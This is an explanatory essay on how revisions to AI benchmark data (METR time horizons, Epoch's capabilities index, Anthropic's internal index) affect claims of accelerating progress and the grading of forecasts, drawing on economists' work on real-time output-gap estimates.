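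On November 20, METR published results from a new task suite, TH2, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The suite includes much longer tasks and tasks that depend on judgment. In one judgment task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

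Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. TH1.1 gave doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so the new figure looks like a speedup compared with the first and a slowdown compared with the second. TH2 also uses a different set of tasks, so a fair comparison requires testing the same models on both suites.

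Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. If experts consistently overestimate the time needed for week-long tasks, the new horizons will be too long, and more model runs won't reveal the error.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A task that takes a person longer is not always harder for an AI model, so even perfectly measured human times would be an imperfect guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian studied this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. They used results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to be curved, whereas METR assumes it is a straight line.

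Longer tasks were generally harder for the AI models, but difficulty hardly changed for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's statistical model that used the same slope for all AI models. Most of the improvement in prediction came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the different curves almost coincided.

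Both versions of GPT-4 had horizons under 10 minutes, within the flat region, where a small change in a model's estimated ability can move its horizon a long way. GPT-4 (1106) had one of the largest revisions from TH1 to TH1.1, losing more than half its horizon, but this may represent only a small difference in what it could do.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's published trend. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth METR found, but they warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than those in the current data.

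A more general objection is that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that without such units, we cannot establish that AI is improving exponentially or that a particular model was a big leap. The flat region is an example of this problem. The horizons can still show that models now complete tasks of a length they used to fail, but equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in capability.

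### Growth rates and levels

Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

The reason is that the doubling time depends only on the ratio between horizons:

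doubling time = days elapsed / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon).

If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length does affect the trend. Suppose the true times are proportional to the recorded times raised to the power 1.1. Then the logarithm of every ratio is 10% larger, and the true doubling time is about 9% shorter. This could happen if METR's most skilled workers took the hardest tasks and finished them unusually fast. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the available data and asked METR for the information needed.

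Even a large error in one model's horizon has a limited effect on the doubling time estimated over a long period. The horizon doubled 7.7 times from GPT-4 (0314), at 3.5 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The private-task figure for Opus 4.6 is 40% lower, which reduces the number of doublings to 6.9 and lengthens the doubling time by only about 11%.

Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. The switch to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 21%. But both the old and new estimates imply that horizons more than quadrupled each year, so the evidence for rapid growth on this kind of task is strong, though the exact rate is uncertain by at least a fifth.

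Growth between two successive models is much less certain. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which then had a horizon of about five hours. On the full set of tasks, the new model's horizon is about 2.4 times as long. On the private tasks alone, it is only about 1.4 times as long, assuming Opus 4.5 stays at five hours, since its horizon changed little without the public tasks.

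## Detecting faster progress from the latest data points

To tell whether AI progress has recently sped up, analysts must rely on the newest few models, whose scores are the least settled. Economists have the same problem with the output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its trend. Central banks use the gap to judge whether an economy needs support or restraint, so they need it for the current quarter, the last point in the data.

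Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested how reliable such estimates would have been. They applied eight ways of fitting a trend to American output between 1966 and 1997, using the old vintages that Croushore and Stark had collected. For each quarter they made three estimates:

- The real-time estimate uses the vintage available in that quarter.
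- The quasi-real-time estimate uses the latest data, here from early 2000, but cuts them off at that quarter.
- The final estimate uses the latest data for the whole period, including later quarters.

The total revision then splits into two parts:

final − real-time = (quasi-real-time − real-time) + (final − quasi-real-time).

The first bracket is the effect of revising the data, because both estimates in it cover the same quarters. The second is the effect of adding data from later quarters.

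The table shows the typical size of each part for four of the methods, as a percentage of output. The figures come from the 2001 working-paper version. They are root mean squares, so the parts don't add up to the total.

| Trend | Total revision | From revised data | From later quarters | Real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line with a bend in 1973 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 22% |
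| Hodrick-Prescott filter (a smooth curve) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 41% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 35% |
| Straight line | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 49% |

The revisions were about as large as the output gaps. A policymaker using a straight-line trend would have been wrong nearly half the time about whether output was above or below trend. Most of the revision came from adding data for later quarters, so perfect first releases of GDP would not have solved the problem.

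Later quarters matter so much because a trend line is least certain at its ends, where there are data points on only one side to constrain it. If a straight line is fitted through nine evenly spaced scores, a five-point error in the middle score moves the line there by about 0.6 points. The same error in the last score moves the end of the line by 1.9 points.

All eight methods put the gap too low around the peaks of business cycles, when a correct estimate would have been especially useful. The errors also tended to persist. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, so several similar readings in a row were little evidence that the estimate was right. Adding inflation data to two of the models didn't make them more reliable, because they then had more parameters to estimate.

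*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* replies that an inaccurate estimate can still be useful if its stated range reflects the real uncertainty. Orphanides and van Norden had checked the ranges for four of their models. Two models' ranges were much too narrow for the later revisions. The other two models' ranges were about the right width, but they included zero in virtually every quarter, so they could hardly ever show whether the economy was above or below trend.

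### One scale for many benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks saturate too soon to provide a long series. Epoch AI therefore combines them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, sets out the approach. It resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. In the current version, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

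1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, where α is 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own level, but worse at separating models far above or below it.

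Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the table of scores alone. This lets it compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results for other models connect the benchmarks. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Old scores change when new data arrive because the fit estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together. Epoch AI confirms that values may shift slightly even for models with no new results. For example, a strong new model might do badly on a benchmark that had looked easy. The fit would then raise the benchmark's difficulty a little, which would also raise the scores of older models that had done well on it.

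Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a change in the estimated distance between them can shift scores along the whole scale. Suppose new data reduce that distance by 5% but leave a third model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged. If the third model was at 160, it moves to 130 + 30/0.95, or about 161.6. This rescaling multiplies every slope by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether progress has sped up, but a revision that moves new models more than old ones does.

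Each release of the index is therefore a new version of the whole history, whereas most GDP revisions change only recent periods. To see what the ECI trend looked like a year ago, a researcher needs a copy of the index from that date.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

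Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another could bend once. A third used one line for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, and a separate line for all other models. The other five could steepen continuously, and the most extreme of them reached infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding windows. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured how well the curve predicted later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated this. The main measure was the prediction error over the six months after each cutoff. Because more frequent releases could make progress look faster, Epoch AI also tried four ways of selecting and spacing the models, and reached the same broad conclusions.

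Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three measures had accelerated, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the measures best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate of growth.

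A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 index best. Developers may have trained less for its unusual conditions, but this result is weaker evidence than the others because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Forecasts made with later data

In Orphanides and van Norden's terms, these were quasi-real-time tests. Epoch AI took ECI scores from its current archive and time horizons from METR's revised TH1.1 series, then cut them off at past dates. The earliest cutoffs were January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI. A real-time test was impossible for the early cutoffs because METR first published time horizons in 2025 and the ECI scale depends on GPT-5, released that same year.

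The forecast errors are probably smaller than those a forecaster would have faced at the time. They include the error from not having seen later models, which is like the larger part of the output gap revisions, but they leave out revisions to the scores. Score revisions can be large for time horizons, as METR's switch to TH1.1 showed. The early data also reflect later information, because a 2023 model's current score depends partly on benchmark difficulties estimated with results from 2025 and 2026.

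All eight curves had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the size of the errors. METR's revision is also somewhat reassuring, because it shortened the doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 by about a fifth each, so the apparent speedup between the two periods barely changed.

Epoch AI also chose its curves with hindsight, which is a harder problem. When Orphanides and van Norden tested a trend with a bend at the end of 1973, they let the method use the bend only from 1977, because nobody could reasonably have included it much earlier. In 2026, Epoch AI proposed separate lines for reasoning models after seeing how well those models had done. An analyst in mid-2024 would have had no reason to include those lines. Their success is good evidence that they describe what happened, but weaker evidence that someone could have forecast it.

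One of the measures, the mathematics index, also included FrontierMath results from before Epoch AI's June 2026 correction. The effect on the trend is probably small, because the index uses results on individual questions, and a faulty question that no model can get right looks like a very difficult one. If the faults distorted the trend, they probably hid some of the strongest models' gains.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

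In April 2026, Anthropic used a similar method to check whether its own progress was speeding up. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), an internal version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks connect the two datasets, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

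Anthropic plotted AECI against time, keeping only models that had raised its own record, and chose one of them as a breakpoint. It fitted one line to the period before the breakpoint and another to the period after it:

slope ratio = slope of the later line / slope of the earlier line.

A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest came from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and the highest from a break at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is based on only two models.

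Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, which left few that could help place it on the scale. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

The published error bars may understate the uncertainty. Anthropic refitted the AECI 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the range containing 95% of the results. Because these samples overlap heavily, the results would spread only half as widely as those from entirely new sets of benchmarks of the original size if the AECI were a simple average. It is more complicated than that, so the factor of two is only a rough guide.

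Anthropic also ran a check that is closer to a real-time estimate than Epoch AI's tests. It refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The system card gives no figures for this check, but it does report that the size of the upward bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method.

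### What one new point can do

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each scores three points higher than the last, from 100 in month 0 to 115 in month 15. On that trend, the next model would score 118 in month 18, but it scores 122. The table shows the slope ratio for three breakpoints, first with data through month 18 and then after adding a model that scores 125 in month 21, again three points higher than the last.

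| Breakpoint | Ratio after the model scoring 122 | Ratio after the model scoring 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Month 12 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| Month 15 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

If the month-18 model had scored 118 as expected, all three ratios would have been 1. One model four points above the trend raises them to between 1.4 and 2.33. With the latest breakpoint, the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 3.7 if the new score is off by up to four points either way.

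Progress in this example jumped once but otherwise kept the same pace. Fitting two lines can't distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration when only one model has come out since the change. The next model's score helps to distinguish them, because it should be about 125 after a single jump but 129 if progress had become 2.33 times as fast.

### Later Claude models

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic compared both with the trend line for its earlier record-setting models, a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its greater size. If so, the jump came from building a larger kind of model and won't necessarily happen again. Claude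 Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend.

Neither Opus model affected the slope ratio, because neither set a record. Counting only record-setting models keeps weaker models from obscuring the best available performance, but after a large jump, it also prevents a model on the old trend from lowering the ratio.

The table shows the scores Anthropic has published since then. The Mythos Preview figure is the highest for any version of that model, as recalculated in June.

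| Model | Date of score (2026) | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | June | 158.9 | 156.2–162.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

If the earlier gain was compounding, Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to be further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview had been. It was about the same distance above, so Anthropic concluded that the line had shifted up once and then continued at its earlier slope.

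A rough calculation supports this, but not conclusively. Mythos 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points more. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, nine weeks would add 2.3 points. Nine weeks would add 4.4 points at 1.86 times that pace and 10.1 points at 4.3 times. The result is strong evidence against the highest ratio, 4.3, continuing, but it can't rule out the lowest, 1.86, because the two-point difference between the expected 4.4 and the actual 2.4 is well within the margin of error.

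Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio because its score, though nominally the highest yet, was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the ratio, because it raised the top score by less than a point. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive".

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 was on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview. Taken at face value, it scored only 0.7 points higher than Mythos 5 after about three months, while the old pace would have added more than three points. But Anthropic refits the whole index for each new vintage, so part of that difference could come from revision. Anthropic's August risk report had noted early signs of potential acceleration.

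### Whether to wait for more data

The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is much stronger than the evidence for another in 2026. When Epoch AI ran its tests, it had data on well over a year of models released after reasoning models arrived, so the change in slope was no longer at the end of the series. The 2024 acceleration also has a plausible cause, since around that time developers began using more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, and more computing power while models worked on an answer.

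The main objection is that the measures may share a fault. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmarks are partly shaped by the models they measure, so the same artifact could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons. Epoch AI warns that all three accelerating measures focus on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. The speedup on such tasks is well supported, but it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

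The best evidence of a lasting change in 2026 is that Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all stayed above the old trend, which makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview's score was luck. But scores can stay above the old trend without rising faster than before. The models were also tested on many of the same benchmarks, so their scores could all be too high for the same reason. Errors in estimates of the output gap similarly persisted from quarter to quarter.

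Waiting can also mislead if analysts treat the later data as final. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* found that output gap estimates can change a lot even after many years. The Federal Reserve's real-time estimates seemed to have improved since the mid-1990s, but the improvement looked much smaller once the final estimates included revisions made after the global financial crisis. A gradual acceleration would be even harder to date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post about Ho and colleagues' paper, acknowledges that their method assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more continuous.

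The AECI's error bars give a rough idea of how long an analyst would have to wait to detect a doubling of the pace. Recent scores are uncertain by about four points either way. If the errors in two scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 5.7 points (4 × √2). At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would gain 13.6 points a year on the old trend, so they would take about five months to exceed that margin. The wait would be shorter if shared benchmarks make some of the errors cancel, and about ten months if the true error bars are twice as wide. In the five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

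## Which version of the data should settle a forecast

Suppose an economist had predicted that American output would grow at an annual rate of 7% in the first quarter of 1977. The government's first estimate was 5.2%, so the forecast looked 1.8 percentage points too high. Growth was 9.6% in the 1981–82 data, making the forecast 2.6 points too low, and 4.9% in the 2004 data, making it 2.1 points too high. Anyone grading the forecast has to choose one of these values as the "actual".

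Economists have four main options. The first release is available quickly, uses the definitions forecasters knew, and is the figure that markets and governments reacted to. But if it contains an error e, then

first − forecast = (final − forecast) + e,

so a forecaster who predicted the final value exactly would still get an error of e.

A value from a fixed later date, such as the third monthly release or the first annual revision, reflects more complete data and gives every quarter the same time to be revised. But the date is arbitrary, and errors found after it don't count.

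The last value published before a redefinition includes as many corrections as possible without changing what the forecaster was predicting. However, one quarter's value may include several years of revisions and another's only a few months' worth.

The latest available data are usually the best guide to what happened in the economy. But they mix old and new definitions, and a forecast's grade can change whenever the data are revised again.

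Researchers have not agreed on which vintage to use. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* surveys earlier work and finds no clear best vintage. Zarnowitz (1985) preferred the last value before a benchmark revision, Croushore (2019) used the first annual revision, and Romer and Romer (2000) used the third release. Some published results change with the choice of vintage.

### Why forecasting models look better on revised data

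The data that go into a forecast matter too. Stark and Croushore (2002) showed in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* that testing a forecasting model on revised data can understate its errors.

A simple model shows why. Suppose next quarter's growth depends on this quarter's:

next = a × current + u,

where u is a shock nobody can predict. A forecaster working in real time has only an early estimate of current growth, which is off by a revision r still to come. The forecast is therefore a × (current − r), and its error is u + a × r. If u and r are unrelated and average zero, the mean squared error is

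var(u) + a² × var(r).

A researcher who runs the same model years later has the revised value of current growth, so the second term disappears. If a is 0.5 and u and r each have a standard deviation of two points, the typical error is 2.24 points in real time and 2.0 points on revised data. The same model therefore looks about 11% more accurate when the researcher runs it than when the forecaster did.

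Researchers can also use revised data to choose the model itself. Stark and Croushore found that the vintage affected how many past quarters a simple model should include but made little difference to some other forecasting questions. Measures of accuracy could vary with the vintage when they covered only five years of quarterly data, or 20 forecasts. Stark and Croushore recommended using real-time data to compare new models with forecasts made at the time.

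AI forecasts often have much shorter records than that. A 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict the best year-end scores on just five benchmarks. In a test on today's corrected scores, a new statistical method could easily beat their median forecast.

### A capability or a published number

For AI forecasts, the choice of actual value should depend on what the forecaster predicted. The argument has four premises:

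- A forecast predicts either a capability, meaning what models will be able to do, or a published number, meaning what an evaluator will report.
- The wording of the question decides which. "METR will report a horizon of 13 hours" is about a number. "A model will complete half of the software tasks that take an expert 13 hours" is about a capability.
- The number published by the deadline settles a forecast of a published number, even if it later proves wrong. The best later measurement settles a forecast of a capability.
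- A redefinition changes what evaluators are measuring, so a redefinition made after the forecast should not count for or against the forecaster.

FrontierMath shows how different the two grades can be. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was 40%, almost exactly the best published score at the end of 2025, 40.7%. But the later audit found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. If the best model got no credit on those problems, it solved about 71% of the sound ones. Anyone who meant that models would be able to solve 40% of such problems would then have been about 31 points too low.

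Understanding the test is part of forecasting, so someone who predicted a low score because they suspected a faulty answer key deserves credit, but only for predicting the published number. To get credit for a view about capability as well, they would have to state it separately.

It can also be hard to tell a correction from a redefinition. METR's switch from TH1 to TH1.1 was some of both, so a judge has to decide whether the new time horizons still measure what the original question was about. Having results for the same models on both versions makes that decision less arbitrary, but the judge still has to make it.

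Cancelling a question after a redefinition can distort a forecaster's record. Suppose evaluators ask ten questions about whether models will pass some level. Models pass it in four cases and fall short in four. In the other two, they improve so much that the test can no longer measure them, and the evaluators cancel the questions. Models passed the level six times out of ten, but the record shows four out of eight. A forecaster who gave every question a 60% chance matched the true rate but looks too optimistic about AI progress.

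Nikola, a LessWrong user, asked roughly a dozen METR staff how long the best 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported a comparable measure. On average, they gave a 68% chance of more than 16 hours and a 29% chance of more than 32 hours. But they gave only about a 60% chance that such a question would have a clear answer, partly because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

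### A 13-hour time horizon

Suppose a question had asked whether METR would report a 50% horizon of at least 13 hours for any model by the end of February 2026. The answer would be yes based on METR's February 20 estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but no based on the corrected estimate of just under 12 hours from March 3.

The forecast resolves yes if it is settled by the first release or the value on February 28, and no if it is settled by the value at the end of April. Using the last value before a redefinition also gives no, because the March change wasn't a redefinition. It corrected a mistake without changing the tasks or the quantity being measured. Since the question is about what METR would report by a deadline, yes is the right answer.

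If the question had been about the model's ability, neither figure could have settled it, because thirteen hours was well inside the 95% confidence interval. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the original study, warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. A grader could reasonably leave the capability question open or use a threshold further from the estimate.

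On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, the question *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* avoided the problem. It covered models released by February 28 but used METR's figures as of April 30, which gave METR two months to test the models and correct mistakes. The possible answers were also wide ranges, so 14.5 and 12 hours both fell in the 8-to-16-hour range. One trader had explicitly considered the chance that METR would revise its method and push the result into a higher range.

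Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* was more exposed to revisions. It listed several thresholds, including 14 hours, and each could be resolved early once a model passed it. Resolving the 14-hour answer on February 20 would have paid traders based on an estimate that METR withdrew 11 days later. Later models passed 14 hours anyway, so the year-end answer would have been the same.

A correction can also move the answers to two related questions in opposite directions. *tdko's Shortform* notes that the March fix lowered some 50% horizons but slightly raised 80% horizons.

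### How forecasting platforms write their rules

Platforms differ on which value counts and what happens if the measure changes. The table summarizes the rules for several questions.

| Question | Value that counts | If the measure changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Best METR horizon for models released by February 2026 | METR's figure as of April 30 | Use the most comprehensive set of tasks; possibly cancel if METR publishes only separate results for subsets |
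| Best METR horizon for models released by August 2026 | METR's headline figure after a two-month wait | Cancel if the new tasks are not comparable |
| An 80% horizon of three hours in 2026 | Any METR estimate made during the year | – |
| Doubling time of METR's horizons in 2026 | Best fit as of December 31 | Use a clear successor of comparable difficulty; a named judge decides |
| Top model on the Arena leaderboard, December 2026 | The ranking at a set hour on December 31 | On Polymarket, wait for the site to return; if it never does, the answer is "Other" |

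Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* takes its question about an 80% horizon from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The question counts an estimate made at any time in the year, so one overestimate can produce a yes, but an underestimate can't produce a no if another estimate passes the threshold. This is the winner's curse again, and the chance of a mistaken yes rises with the number of models tested.

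The doubling-time question comes from AI Digest's 2026 survey. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, its rules let the judge adjust or disqualify scores that contamination has substantially raised. The judge, Eli Lifland, co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. A named judge can deal with problems the rules didn't foresee, but one who has published forecasts on the same subject has an interest in the result.

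Even with a good judge, replacing the data can change the answer to this question. One trader pointed out that TH1.1 had raised the late-2025 horizons, which makes growth during 2026 look slower. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, for example, rose from 289 minutes to 320. If the best model a year later had a horizon of 24 hours, the doubling time calculated from those two endpoints would be 5.2 months with the old figure and 5.5 with the new one. These fall in different answer ranges on Manifold, where each range is half a month wide. The actual question uses a line fitted through several models, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

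Real-money markets use the strictest rule: they settle on the ranking at a fixed time. According to DeFi Rate, a site that covers prediction markets, the exchange Kalshi settles bets on the top model on Arena's leaderboard using the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, while Polymarket uses the ranking at noon. A later correction can't change who gets paid, but a change to the leaderboard during those two hours could lead the exchanges to settle the same bet differently. A fixed cutoff suits a bet, but a researcher who wants to know which model was better has no reason to ignore later corrections.

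Forecasting studies that don't pay out winnings can revise their grades when the data changes. Epoch AI first reported the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, as 66.3%, and later changed it to 72.6%. The median forecast in one survey had been 60%, so the revision doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The survey also cancelled a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, because OpenAI had removed that category from its safety policy.

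OSWorld also has a successor, OSWorld-Verified. *Checking in on AI-2027* used scores from the newer test to grade a forecast about the original one. After a reader noticed, the author added a note arguing that the two were interchangeable for this purpose. Results for the same models on both tests would be better evidence of that than the similar names. Even developers mix them up. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced every mention of "OSWorld" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with "OSWorld-Verified".

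### The AI 2027 forecast for SWE-bench Verified

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described how AI might develop through 2027. The post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) discussed the scenario's forecast, made in a footnote, that "mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified." The footnote didn't name a source for the score or specify a test setup.

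The setup made a large difference, but even the most generous one produced a score below 85%. In mid-2025, leading models scored about 73% with one attempt per task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% when it could make several attempts in parallel and choose among them. OpenAI's codex-1 scored 83.9% when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts passed. AI Digest's survey excluded this last measure, which is generous because a programmer wouldn't have the hidden tests needed to identify the right attempt.

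In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compared its own forecast of 85% with a best score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress on the test surprisingly slow. The score had risen 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also predicted too high a score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 80.9%.

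Faulty tasks may explain part of the miss. In January 2026, Epoch AI doubted that faults had held scores near 80%. Other analyses had put the error rate at only 5% to 10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks. OpenAI's audit, published later, found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the test.

The total miss can be split into an error about AI and an error of the test:

85 − 74.5 = (85 − s) + (s − 74.5),

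where s is the model's success rate on the sound tasks. Nobody has published how many of the 82 faulty tasks Claude Opus 4.1 passed, so the table tries three possibilities. It assumes that the other 418 tasks were sound and that the score covered all 500.

| Faulty tasks passed | Success rate on sound tasks (s) | Error about AI (points) | Error of the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1% | −4.1 | 14.6 |
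| 31, as GPT-5.2 did | 81.7% | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| 82 | 69.5% | 15.5 | −5.0 |

A positive error about AI means the forecast was too high. Claude Opus 4.1 was weaker on this benchmark than GPT-5.2, so it probably passed no more than about 31 of the faulty tasks. In that case, it solved between 82% and 89% of the sound tasks, and the faults account for most or all of the forecast error.

Two things could make the forecast look worse. If the model remembered solutions to some of the sound tasks, its unaided success rate was lower than the table shows. If the forecasters had already allowed for 5% to 10% of the tasks being faulty, their forecast of 85% implied that models would solve about 89% to 94% of the sound ones.

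As a prediction of the published score, the forecast was still wrong by 10.5 points. The test already had these faults when the forecasters chose it, so nobody changed the definition afterward. Models did reach the predicted score later, with Claude Mythos Preview scoring 93.9% in April 2026, about eight months after the forecast's mid-2025 period ended.

A high score would also have meant less than many readers assumed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the software projects reviewed solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR did not call this a basic limit on what they could do. But the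 result is evidence against reading an 85% score to mean that agents could finish 85% of real programming jobs.

Forecasts, like data, can have more than one version. In the graph published with *AI 2027*, the curve for METR's 80% time horizon contained an error. In August 2025, tdko compared GPT-5's 25-minute horizon with that curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year, and called the gap strong evidence against the forecast. One of the forecasters replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model, apologized, and accepted that it was reasonable to judge them on it. In a later grading, adjusted for TH1.1, the group found that progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. They were right to publish both figures, because readers relied on the published curve, while the other trajectory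 is a better test of the model behind it.

### What an archive of benchmark scores needs

Anyone who wants to grade a forecast against a particular vintage of the data needs a copy of that vintage. For economic data, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps old vintages in a public archive called ALFRED. ALFRED stores each value with the period during which it was current, so a user can choose a past date and get a whole series as it stood then, without knowing when the revisions happened.

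An archive of benchmark scores would need dates like these, plus the information that lets someone work out why a score changed:

- The result on each item, with the model's saved answer, so that evaluators can regrade it with a corrected key.
- The version of the benchmark, including its questions, reference answers and grading program.
- The test setup, including the prompt, tools, token limit and exact version of the model.
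- Old versions of the benchmark in working order, with results for some of the same models on the old and new versions.

Epoch AI already records much of this. Its page for the first version of FrontierMath has a dated changelog, version numbers and the full prompt. The changelog shows that Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 and reran only a selection of recent, strong models. Without that entry, a reader might mistake the effect of the larger budget for progress.

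The page also separates wrong answers from technical failures. For Gemini 3 Pro, 10 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 counted as incorrect because the connection to the model kept failing. If it had solved all ten, its score would have been about 41% instead of 38%.

The table compares ALFRED with what Epoch AI and METR keep in public.

| | ALFRED | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old values | Every archived vintage, by date | Old FrontierMath version on its own page, with a dated changelog | TH1 and TH1.1 results on one page |
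| Detailed results | Published series, not individual survey returns | Full records for public FrontierMath problems only | Results of individual runs, but not all the raw data on human times |
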